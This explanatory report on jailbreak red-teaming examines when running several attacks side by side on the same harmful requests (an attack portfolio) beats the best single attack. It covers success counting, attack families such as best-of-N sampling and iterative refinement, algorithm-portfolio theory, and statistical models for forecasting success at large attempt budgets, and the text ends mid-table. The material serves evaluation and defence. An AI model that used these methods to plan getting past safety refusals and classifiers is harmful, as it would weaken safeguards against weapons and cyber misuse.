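# Running several jailbreak attacks side by side: when a portfolio beats the best single attack, and how to choose it from past data

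## What is an attack portfolio, and how is its success counted?

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop them from helping with tasks such as building weapons and breaking into computers. They train the model to refuse such requests, and many also add filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described jailbreaks in a 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model". They range in severity from those that unlock a single minor behaviour to those that work across a wide range of harmful requests, which testers call universal jailbreaks.

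An attack portfolio is a set of jailbreak methods that a tester runs independently on the same harmful request. It succeeds if any of the methods succeeds. Combining methods can help because researchers have published dozens of them, and they do not all fail on the same requests. The name comes from algorithm portfolios in computer science, where several solvers work on one problem side by side. A portfolio may not be the best use of a tester's money, since each run of one method leaves fewer runs for the others.

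### Why developers look for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. So developers start looking for jailbreaks before release, using red teams (people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf). For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI checked in 2026 that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked, then ran new rounds with automated attackers. OpenAI reported in a separate post that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

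Outside testers also pose as attackers. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, they had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried. But the effort required had risen, from 10 minutes of an expert's time for one system to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the institute, some of which led to product fixes and some to further training of the classifiers, the smaller AI systems that monitor for misuse.

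The search for jailbreaks continues after release because even a large search can miss one. In June 2026, the cybersecurity news outlet SC Media reported that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had drawn about 100,000 attempts on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. Within weeks, however, a jailbreak had prompted US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

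### The parts of a test

A test begins with a harmful request, usually from a public list such as HarmBench, which has 400. An attack method is a procedure that searches for an input that will get a model to comply with the request. The target is the model under test together with any defence around it, since defences change which attacks work. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) starts from the observation that an attack may succeed against one combination of model and defence and fail against another.

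A judge, either a person or a program, then decides whether the response counts as a jailbreak. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a pipeline in which the attacker produces a prompt, the target produces a response and the judge returns a 1 or a 0. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the other two steps do. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one translation-based attack scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with one that rated how specific and convincing the answers were.

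The attempt budget is the number of tries, queries or dollars that the tester allows for each request. These units are hard to convert into one another because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, two attacks that draw the same number of responses from the target may differ greatly in how much computing they need. Some testers therefore measure the budget in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with their toolkit would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one field of misuse. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding one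 would probably cost more than $14,000, but warns that the two models held only "against the specific attacks we ran".

### The main families of attack

The simplest attacks rewrite the request once and send it. Best-of-N attacks generate many random variations of the request and keep whichever one works. Other attacks use a second language model to revise the prompt based on the target's replies. Gradient-based search needs access to the target's internals to calculate which changes to the input would make compliance more likely.

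That grouping roughly follows *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them all against 10 models with the same judge. Its scheme also includes methods that refine a prompt by internal rules without consulting the target. A second axis is how an attack packages the request: as a paraphrase, inside a story, in a formal format such as code, in disguise, or in some mixture of these. Two attacks can search in the same way but package the request differently, so a set that looks uniform on one axis may be varied on the other.

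Timm and colleagues use a coarser division: static attacks, which build the prompt without using the target's responses, and dynamic attacks, which search against the live target and adapt. The first version of the FAR.AI leaderboard leaves out dynamic attacks, so the good results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were measured only against static ones.

### Counting successes

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds. If a tester allows 50 tries per request, a request counts the same whether the attack succeeds once or all 50 times.

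For that reason the number of tries belongs in the name of the score. ASR@1 is the share of requests that an attack breaks with a single attempt, and ASR@N the share that it breaks within N attempts. If every attempt on a request has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen and colleagues consider an attack that succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 1%. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, so a bigger budget of attempts can easily be mistaken for a better attack. The formula is unlikely to fit a whole test set, because real requests differ in difficulty and some attacks use failed attempts to adjust later ones.

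When several attacks are used, success is counted per request. The table shows made-up results for three attacks, each tried once on each of the same five requests.

| Request | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | held | held | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken | held | broken |
| 3 | broken | broken | held | broken |
| 4 | held | held | broken | broken |
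| 5 | held | held | held | held |
| ASR@1 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Attack A has the highest success rate over the whole set, which makes it the single best attack and the rival that a portfolio has to beat. The 80% in the last column is the union coverage, the share of requests that at least one attack breaks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, define it formally. If S(v) is the set of requests that attack v breaks and P is the set of all requests in the test, then

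union coverage = |⋃ S(v)| / |P|,

where the union runs over all the attacks in the set. (Their own attacks are different settings of one method, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Suppose the tester can run only two of the three attacks. Ranking them by past success rate would select A and B, but that pair covers 60% of requests, no more than A alone, because A already breaks every request that B breaks. A and C cover 80%, even though C is the weakest attack in the table. C succeeds on requests where A fails, a property called complementarity.

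The success rates in the bottom row don't show how the attacks overlap. Rates of 60%, 40% and 20% are compatible with any union coverage from 60%, if the weaker attacks only repeat A's successes, to 100%, if A and B never overlap. To know the true figure, a tester needs an attack record, a table of past results that shows which attack broke which request on which target. Without one, a tester can estimate the union by assuming that the attacks succeed independently and multiplying their failure rates. *ASCII Attack* (2026) does this for three attacks and estimates an average union of 77.0%, against 62.6% for one of the three alone. That estimate could be too high or too low. For A and B in the table, the same method would give 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%, but the actual count is 60%.

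Union coverage can never be lower than the success rate of the best member, so if every member gets its own full budget, the portfolio ties or beats the best member by definition. Maple and colleagues ran three versions of an attack in which one model refines prompts for another, with up to three rounds of refinement each, against the small open model Mistral-7B. The best version broke 69% of 100 requests and the union of all three broke 88%, but the union could use up to nine rounds per request, compared with three for the best version. When the union was also limited to three rounds, one for each version, it broke only 48%. On a second model, Qwen3-0.6B, the union broke 66% with three rounds and the best version broke 75%.

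This does not show that portfolios lose. Later rounds of refinement build on earlier ones, which favours staying with one version, and the tester learns which version was best only after running all of them. Maple and colleagues wanted to know how many requests a defender has to worry about, and union coverage is the right number for that. To decide how to spend a testing budget, however, a tester has to compare the portfolio with the single best attack given the same total budget.

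The best attack can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random variation of the prompt did worse than a competing method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A tester who chose between the two by ASR@1 and then allowed 15 attempts would therefore be using the less successful method.

### Portfolios, merged attacks and chained attacks

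In this literature, "ensemble attack" usually means a merged attack, which combines several techniques into one method, rather than a portfolio. *EnJa* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "ensemble jailbreak" for a single prompt that combines a technique that works on the wording of the request with one that relies on gradient-based search. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) builds one search procedure from components of several published methods and also calls it an ensemble attack. FAR.AI calls a combination of techniques in one input "composite". Each of these merged attacks makes its attempts as a single method and succeeds or fails as one.

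A chained attack applies each step to the output of the previous one. In *RedEvoAgent* (2026), for example, an attacking agent has seven jailbreak tools and applies them to the current prompt, so a second tool starts from what the first one produced.

The members of a portfolio, by contrast, all start from the original request, and none uses information from the others. They need not run at the same time. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* orders a library of 30 attacks and tries them one after another until one succeeds or the budget runs out, and this is still a portfolio. If the budget covers every member, the order affects how soon the tester can stop but not the union coverage.

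The distinction matters when choosing attacks from past data. A tester with a record of A and C can work out what the two would have achieved as a portfolio by reading across the rows, as in the table. The tester can't do this for a prompt that merges A with C, or for a chain that feeds A's output to C, because nobody has run those. Merging can also do harm. When Timm and colleagues combined techniques at random, some of the techniques made no difference to the success rate or lowered it. Adding an attack to a portfolio cannot lower union coverage; at worst, it uses up attempts that another member would have used better. A merged attack can itself be a member of a portfolio.

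Running every known attack on every request takes a lot of work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), which covers 70 jailbreaks and 15 language models, involved judging about 12 million query-response pairs. A tester with a fixed budget first has to know whether spreading it over several attacks succeeds on more requests than using it all on the best one. If it does, the tester has to choose which attacks to include, and records of past tests are the obvious place to look. But developers replace their models every few months and fix the vulnerabilities that testers report, so it is uncertain how long a set chosen from those records will stay effective.

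## Why can several solvers run side by side beat the best one?

On a fixed budget, each member of a portfolio gets less time than the single best method would get alone, so something has to make up for the lost time. Computer scientists worked out what that could be in the 1990s while studying combinatorial search, which means finding an arrangement that satisfies a list of constraints, such as a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. A program that does this is called a solver. It corresponds to an attack method in jailbreak testing because it tries possibilities until one works. Many solvers make some choices at random, so two runs of the same solver on the same problem can take very different amounts of time.

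### Ten copies of an erratic solver

Imagine a solver that takes either 1 minute or 1,000 minutes, with equal chance and no sign beforehand of which it will be. Its mean time is 500.5 minutes. Now start ten independent copies on ten processors and stop them all as soon as one finishes. This takes 1,000 minutes only if all ten copies are slow, which has a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The mean time is therefore

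(1,023/1,024) × 1 + (1/1,024) × 1,000 ≈ 1.98 minutes.

Ten processors running for 1.98 minutes do about 20 processor-minutes of work, roughly a twenty-fifth of what one copy needs on average.

A solver that has the same small chance of success in every minute, say 1 in 500, also takes about 500 minutes on average. The first of ten copies running side by side finishes in about 50 minutes, but together they still use about 500 processor-minutes. A copy that has been running for an hour is no closer to finishing than a new one, so ten minutes of work are equally likely to succeed whether they come from one run or from ten. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N in the previous section is based on the same assumption of a constant chance of success.

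With the erratic solver and a budget of 10 processor-minutes, one long run succeeds half the time, while at least one of ten one-minute runs succeeds 99.9% of the time.

### An idea from finance

The first paper on algorithm portfolios came from Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*. They borrowed the notion of risk from economics and used it to combine existing algorithms into programs "unequivocally preferable to any of the component algorithms". Two of the three explain the method at length in a patent: Huberman and Lukose, in *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, start from two solvers that share one processor. One gets a fraction f₁ of the processor's time and the other gets the rest, f₂. If they would take t₁ and t₂ minutes alone, the pair takes

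t = min(t₁/f₁, t₂/f₂).

Each way of dividing processor time among the solvers gives a mean solution time and a standard deviation, which Huberman and Lukose treat as the risk. Some divisions can be ruled out because another is both faster on average and less risky. The rest form what investors call the efficient frontier, where a lower mean time always comes with more risk.

The best division of processor time can be very uneven. If two copies of the erratic solver each get half a processor, the mean is 501.5 minutes, slightly worse than running one copy alone. But if one copy gets 97% and the other 3%, the mean falls to about 267 minutes. The main copy runs only slightly slower than it would alone, and when it has a slow run, the second copy has an even chance of finishing in 33 minutes.

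Huberman and Lukose found the same pattern on a real task, colouring a network of 100 points with three colours so that no two linked points match. They ran a standard random solver 10,000 times on one such network and calculated the best ways to divide a processor's time between two copies. These gave one copy only 1.3% to 6% of the time. They then tried the 1.3% division on twenty other random networks, without knowing how run times varied on those. Speed improved by 22% on average and risk fell by 10%. These gains are useful but much smaller than those in the made-up example.

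### How one bad choice produces a heavy tail

Real solvers do not have just two possible run times. On many problems, however, very long runs are much more common than under an exponential law, which is the pattern that a constant chance of success produces. A run time T has a heavy tail if, for large t,

P(T > t) ~ C t^(−a),

where C and a are positive constants and a is less than 2. Under an exponential law, waiting a fixed extra time always cuts the share of unfinished runs by the same factor. With a heavy tail and a = 1/2, cutting that share to a tenth takes a wait 100 times as long.

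The exponent a determines whether T has a finite mean and variance. The mean is the integral of P(T > t) over all t, so it is infinite if a ≤ 1, because the integral of t^(−a) then grows without limit. The variance depends in the same way on the integral of t × t^(−a), so it is infinite if a ≤ 2.

Tossing a coin until it has landed heads and tails equally often is a simple process of this kind, with a = 1/2. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) reports 10,000 simulations of an equivalent random walk. Half the walks returned to their starting point after two steps, but 1% took more than 5,000 steps and about 0.1% took more than 200,000.

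Solvers' run times have heavy tails because of the way solvers backtrack. A backtracking solver builds a solution piece by piece and undoes its latest choice when it gets stuck. Suppose it starts a timetable by giving the only physics teacher an hour when the laboratory is closed for cleaning, and detects the clash only when it assigns rooms. No arrangement of the other classes can now work, but because the solver undoes its latest choices first, it may try an enormous number of those arrangements before it moves the physics lesson. A run that happens to choose a workable hour for physics at the start avoids this search.

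Gomes and colleagues explain the tails by arguing that in many problems a few critical variables largely determine the rest, and a solver's rule for finding them is unreliable. A run is short when the solver sets these variables well at the start.

This gives a power law. If the chance of falling into a dead end at least d levels deep is (1/2)^d, and searching one of that depth takes 4^d steps, then P(T > 4^d) is about 2^(−d), which equals (4^d)^(−1/2), so a = 1/2. Each extra level is half as likely but takes four times as many steps, so it adds twice as much to the mean as the level before, and the mean is infinite. The same happens whenever the number of steps grows exponentially with depth at a faster rate than the probability falls.

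To measure such tails, Gomes and colleagues ran randomised solvers up to 10,000 times on one problem, so that differences between problems could not explain the spread. One task was to complete a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. On an 11-by-11 grid with 30% of the cells already filled, half the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million. Across eight combinations of problem and solver, the estimates of a ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, all values for which the mean is infinite.

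None of these means can actually be infinite, because a solver that never repeats itself eventually runs out of possibilities. The power law describes run times over several orders of magnitude, up to a limit that practical searches rarely reach. With a fixed budget, the shape of the curve matters more than whether the mean is infinite. The curve is steep at first and then almost flat, because most runs that finish within a reasonable time do so early.

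Heavy tails are common but not universal. Gomes and colleagues did not find them on some easy problems or on any problem that had no solution, since proving that nothing works requires ruling out every possibility. On a logistics problem, they found a heavy tail with the backtracking solver but not with local search, which starts from a complete but faulty arrangement and repairs it bit by bit. Whether there is a heavy tail therefore depends on both the solver and the problem, and a tester cannot assume that a jailbreak search has one just because it is random.

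### Restarting a single solver

If most successful runs finish early, the simplest remedy is to stop a run early and restart with new random choices. Let p be the chance that a run finishes within some cutoff c. The chance that r runs in a row fail is (1 − p)^r, which shrinks exponentially as r grows, so the total runtime no longer has a heavy tail. The expected total work is at most c/p.

For the erratic solver, a one-minute cutoff gives p = 1/2 and an expected total of 2 processor-minutes. Ten copies run side by side get an answer in about the same time but need about 20 processor-minutes, because nine of them are usually redundant.

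Gomes and colleagues found equally large effects on real problems. On one Latin square, about 70% of runs failed to finish within 300 backtracks. Restarting the solver every 4 backtracks, within the same total of 300, cut the failure rate to about 0.01%. A logistics problem that had taken the original solver 108 minutes took 95 seconds on average with randomised restarts. But on a block-stacking problem, where they saw no sign of a heavy tail, restarts only reduced the time from 30 minutes to 23.

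Choosing the cutoff is the hard part. The table shows the results for the logistics problem, with the cutoff and the mean total work both measured in backtracks.

| Cutoff | Runs that succeed | Mean total work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, 16 backtracks, more than 99% of runs fail. Raising the cutoff to 250 makes each failed run about 16 times as long but only doubles the chance of success. A cutoff of 4 also works poorly, because hardly any run can succeed that quickly.

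A fixed cutoff is the best possible policy for someone who knows the full distribution of run times. Without that knowledge, one schedule of mixed run lengths is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best policy, but Gomes and colleagues found that it often took too long to do so in practice. For very hard problems, they recommend finding a cutoff by trial and error, starting with low values. Parallel copies don't need a cutoff, because a fast copy can finish while a slow one is still running, and this is one reason to accept the extra work of running them.

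### Why larger portfolios favour riskier solvers

Once several processors are available, the solver that is best alone may no longer be the one to run. Suppose that a portfolio has m copies of solver A and n copies of solver B, all with independent luck. The chance that it is still running at time x is

P(A > x)^m × P(B > x)^n.

When many copies of a solver run independently, even a moderate chance of each one finishing early makes it likely that at least one will. A long tail of slow runs hardly matters, because every copy would have to be slow to delay the result.

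*Algorithm Portfolio Design* (Gomes and Selman, 2013; conference paper from 1997) compared mixtures of two solvers that build a 20-by-20 Latin square from an empty grid. One, the quick starter, was more likely to finish within the first five backtracks, and the other, the steadier solver, was ahead after that. Gomes and Selman ran each solver 10,000 times and used the results to calculate how every mixture would perform. With two processors, the best choice was two copies of the steadier solver. With five, replacing two of the steadier copies with quick starters lowered the mean time but slightly raised the risk. With twenty, running only the quick starter gave both the lowest mean time and the lowest risk.

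*Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Gomes, 2001) reprints a longer paper by the same pair, which includes a second test on a logistics problem. The risky solver in that test used depth-first search, following one line of choices as far as it would go before trying another. The more conservative solver used best-bound search, always continuing from the partial solution that looked most promising. After examining 500 partial solutions, depth-first search had found a solution in about half of its runs. After 2,000, it had succeeded in only 55%, compared with about 75% for best-bound search.

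With two processors, best-bound search was clearly better: two copies needed about 700 steps on average, compared with 4,397 for two copies of depth-first search. But the chance that none of ten depth-first copies will succeed within the first 500 steps is only about 1 in 1,000, and with ten processors, running only depth-first search gave the lowest mean. Replacing one of the ten copies with best-bound search gave the lowest risk. With twenty processors, running only depth-first search was best. Total work was lowest with ten processors, and adding more reduced the mean time only slowly.

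These results support running several independent copies in parallel, but they give weaker support for mixing different solvers. In two of the three Latin-square cases, copies of one solver beat any mixture, even though neither solver was better throughout. Gomes and Selman add that mixing cannot help when one solver is ahead at every point on the curve, which they often found on their harder Latin squares.

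That rule depends on the runs being independent, as they are when random solvers work on a single problem. It can fail across a collection of problems, as in the previous section's table, where the weakest attack was still worth adding.

### Luck and aptitude

A portfolio can therefore do well for largely unrelated reasons. Part of its gain may come from running a randomized solver several times, which a tester could do without a second solver. Another part may come from mixing solvers whose run times vary in different ways, such as one that often finishes at once and one that rarely gets badly stuck. Mixing helps at some portfolio sizes, like the five-processor case, and not at others.

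The remaining source is aptitude, meaning that some solvers are good at problems on which others are bad. This is the complementarity between attacks described in the previous section. Restarts cannot replace it, because if solver A can never solve a problem, running A again will not help, while one run of solver B might solve it. Huberman and Lukose describe this as negative correlation, where one procedure does best on the cases that are hardest for the other. They calculated that portfolios become both faster and less risky as the correlation falls.

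*Learning Static Parallel Portfolios of Algorithms*, by Petrik and Zilberstein, isolates this source by treating solvers as deterministic. A deterministic solver does the same thing every time, so it gains nothing from restarts. Petrik and Zilberstein took published run times for 23 solvers on 1,303 satisfiability problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. They then calculated what fixed share of one processor each solver should get.

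The best single solver, zChaff, averaged 372 seconds per problem, and their portfolio averaged 233. On the problems that at least one of the 23 solvers could solve, zChaff averaged 251 seconds and the portfolio 77. All the solvers shared a single processor, so the portfolio had no more computing power than zChaff alone. zChaff got only 9% of the processor time, while a solver called eqsatz got 86%. They suggest this is because zChaff is fast on hard problems but a little slower than some others on the rest.

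The shares were fitted to the same problems that produced these averages, which makes the portfolio look better than it should. Petrik and Zilberstein also fitted shares to five random subsets and scored them on the full collection. The portfolio clearly beat zChaff in four of the five cases. The full collection includes each subset, though, so this test isn't fully independent either.

To tell whether a mixed portfolio benefits from its members' different strengths or only from extra chances to get lucky, a tester can compare it with repeated runs of its best member on the same total budget. If the repeated runs do as well, mixing attacks has not helped.

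### Running every solver or predicting the best one

When solvers are good at different problems, an alternative to running them all is to look at the problem first, predict which solver will be fastest, and run only that one. Researchers call this algorithm selection and, confusingly, often use "portfolio" for the set of solvers they choose from.

In *A Portfolio Approach to Algorithm Selection*, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and colleagues chose among three solvers for deciding the winners of auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods. Their data covered 4,500 auctions. For each solver, they trained a statistical model to predict its run time from features of the auction that were quick to compute. They then ran the solver with the shortest predicted time on each new auction. This was more than three times as fast as always using the best solver, a commercial program, CPLEX, even though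 the other two were much slower on average. Excluding the time to compute the features, the chosen solvers took only 5% longer than perfect choices would have. Most wrong choices did little harm because they happened when two solvers had similar run times.

Running all three at once would have guaranteed that the fastest was among them. But k solvers sharing one processor equally take k times as long as the fastest would alone, on every problem. With three solvers, that could cancel the whole gain that Leyton-Brown and colleagues got from prediction. Still, running every solver needs no predictions, whereas selecting one requires a record of past run times and features that predict them, and a bad choice can mean waiting for a solver that never finishes.

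So predicting which solver will work becomes more attractive as the number of solvers grows, while running them in parallel becomes more attractive when such predictions are harder to make. The two approaches also work well together. Some researchers run a small portfolio for a short time, then make predictions only for the problems that remain unsolved. For jailbreaks, prediction would mean using the harmful request and what is known about the target to judge which attack is most likely to succeed.

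### What parallel runs cost in practice

The calculations above assume that a solver runs as fast beside others as it does alone. Kashgarani and Kotthoff (2021), in *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, tested this assumption, which they believed nobody had done before. They ran all 39 solvers from the main track of a 2018 satisfiability competition on 381 of its problems, first one at a time and then in groups of up to 32 on a 32-core machine. Each solver had a core to itself, but they all shared the machine's memory.

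Running the solvers together slowed them severely. They hit the 5,000-second time limit in 47% of runs when run one at a time, 69% with ten running together, and 86% with 32. The next table gives the average time per problem in seconds, counting each unsolved problem as ten times the limit.

| Way of running | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Fastest solver for each problem, no slowdown | 9,256 |
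| One solver, chosen by the better prediction model | 12,588 |
| Portfolio, 10 solvers at once | 13,062 |
| Portfolio, 20 at once | 17,099 |
| Best single solver, alone | 17,586 |
| Portfolio, 30 at once | 19,970 |
| Portfolio, 32 at once | 21,674 |

The top row shows what a portfolio of all 39 solvers would achieve if they could run together without any overhead. With ten running at a time, the portfolio was still well ahead of the best single solver but slightly below the prediction. With twenty, it was barely ahead of the single solver, and with thirty it was behind. Its actual performance would be worse than these scores, which assume that the fastest of the 39 is always in the group that runs.

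Kashgarani and Kotthoff blame competition for memory and caches, the small fast stores that processors use for recent data. The point at which a portfolio stops helping will therefore vary with the machine and the solvers. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (Gent, McCreesh and colleagues, 2018) found good results on some problems but little general guidance on how best to use many processors.

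Jailbreak attacks that query a model on a company's own servers should suffer much less from this kind of interference, because most of the computing happens on those servers. The attacks do still share the attempt budget.

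## Do jailbreak searches have the long waits that portfolios exploit?

Attacks that keep sending random variations of a request do have long waits, succeeding on the first try for some requests but needing thousands of tries for others. These waits come mainly from differences between requests, so restarting the attack doesn't shorten them. Restarting helped the solvers in the previous section because they had long waits on a single problem. A second attack can help if it works quickly on requests that take the first one many tries.

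### From repeated attempts to a power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. Within 100 variations the figure was 41%, and within 10,000 it was 78%. For most models the results roughly followed the curve

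−log(ASR@N) = a N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that differ from model to model. When ASR is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts that share by about the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

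Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this power-law curve is odd. If each attempt at a request succeeds with constant probability p, the failure rate after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and soon drops below any power law. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, they found that each request's failure rate did fall exponentially, and that the power law appeared only when they averaged over requests.

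The requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with a chance of success below about 1/N per attempt. How fast the average failure rate falls therefore depends on how many requests have very small chances. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that failures fall as N^(−b) for large N if the density of requests with chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Their result also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose failures fell faster than any power law. Every request to that model was broken within the budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline.

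### The Beta model, step by step

Feng and colleagues used this idea to forecast ASR at large budgets. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance θ of being broken on any one attempt and that attempts are independent, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N.

Next, they assume that the chances are spread over the requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

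θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The parameter α determines how many requests have tiny chances of success. If α is below 1, the density rises steeply as the chance approaches zero, so many requests are very hard. A larger β means fewer easy requests. The average chance over all requests is α/(α + β), which is also ASR@1.

Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives the exact share of requests that survive:

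1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the second ratio is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations. ASR@1 is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The factor in square brackets is 1.69, and 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, so about 27% of requests survive 100 attempts and ASR@100 is about 73%. At 1,000 attempts about 10.7% survive, and ASR is 89%. (The short formula fails at one attempt, where it gives a negative success rate.)

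If every request had the same 9% chance of being broken on each attempt, 100 attempts would break more than 99.9% of them. In the Beta example, the average chance is also 9%, but about 12% of requests have a chance below 1 in 1,000.

The number of attempts needed to break a randomly chosen request has a heavy tail in the sense of the previous section, with exponent α. Feng and colleagues fitted the model to 12 combinations of attack, target and judge and found α between 0.15 and 1.44. In ten of the 12, α was below 1, so the mean number of attempts would be infinite if the tail kept this form however many attempts were made.

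### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The 12 combinations came from three attacks, two targets (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. One attack randomly changed the text of the request, another used a trained model to write additions to it, and the third used a reasoning model to rewrite it. Feng and colleagues used the same 159 requests as Hughes and colleagues and made 10,000 attempts on each, so they knew the true ASR@1000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request at random, fitted the model to them and predicted the rest of the curve. They did this five times for each combination.

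Their best version uses the model only for the slope and takes the starting level from the data:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts already made. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave 40% of the failures.

This method predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − θ)^N, was off by an average of 12.04 points. Its weakness is that it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding. For the random-changes attack on GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6% by one judge, while the simple method predicted 77.2% and the Beta model 89.4%. The Beta model's largest error was 6.05 points, and its predictions were more often too low than too high.

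When the number of measurement attempts is fixed, covering more requests is usually better than repeating each one many times. With α = 0.4, β = 4 and a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

### Where the model fits badly

Feng and colleagues tested whether a Beta distribution matched their data. It passed in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. They suggest that the poorly fitting combinations had too many requests for which jailbreak attempts almost always or almost never succeeded.

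Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure of the Beta model in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests against Llama-3.1-8B, with a defence that makes the model check each request before answering. Their version of the Beta model gave an ASR@100 of 55%, but they measured 67%. Because it was this far off on the same attempts it was fitted to, they declined to use it for larger budgets. They attribute the error to a split in the data between requests where nearly every attempt succeeded and a long tail where attempts rarely did. They also used a different fitting method from Feng and colleagues, which may explain some of the error.

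The most direct challenge comes from *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), which argues that there is no fixed exponent. Biroli tested two small Qwen models on 10,000 random variations of each of 400 requests. On the larger model, the slope corresponding to α rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. Biroli's own statistical model replaces the Beta distribution with a log-normal one, which has fewer extremely hard requests. When fitted on 100 attempts, its predictions of the share of requests surviving many more attempts were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.6 to 2 for the Beta model.

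A rising slope means a single attack gains more from a very large budget than the Beta model predicts, which leaves less for a second attack to add. The waits can still be long, though. On the same target model, under a stricter judge, none of the 10,000 variations worked for 25 of the 400 requests.

Judging errors also distort this end of the curve. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. At f = 0.3%, that chance is 95% after 1,000 attempts, so a tester could record almost every request as broken without any real jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every flagged response themselves. Biroli checked a sample by hand and found that, on the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 responses that only the more lenient judge flagged were harmful.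 However, the rising slope also appeared with the stricter judge.

The exponent α also depends on which requests are tested. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people who build test sets deliberately include problems of varying difficulty. A value of α measured on HarmBench is therefore little help in predicting how long an attacker with one particular goal would have to wait.

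### Why the best attack changes with the budget

The Beta model explains how one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, mentioned in the first section, could be worse at the first attempt but ahead by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues estimated α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for the attack that adds text, and α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for the one that makes random changes. The next table shows what the exact formula gives for these values, along with the measured results for 1,000 attempts.

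| Attempts per request | Added text | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
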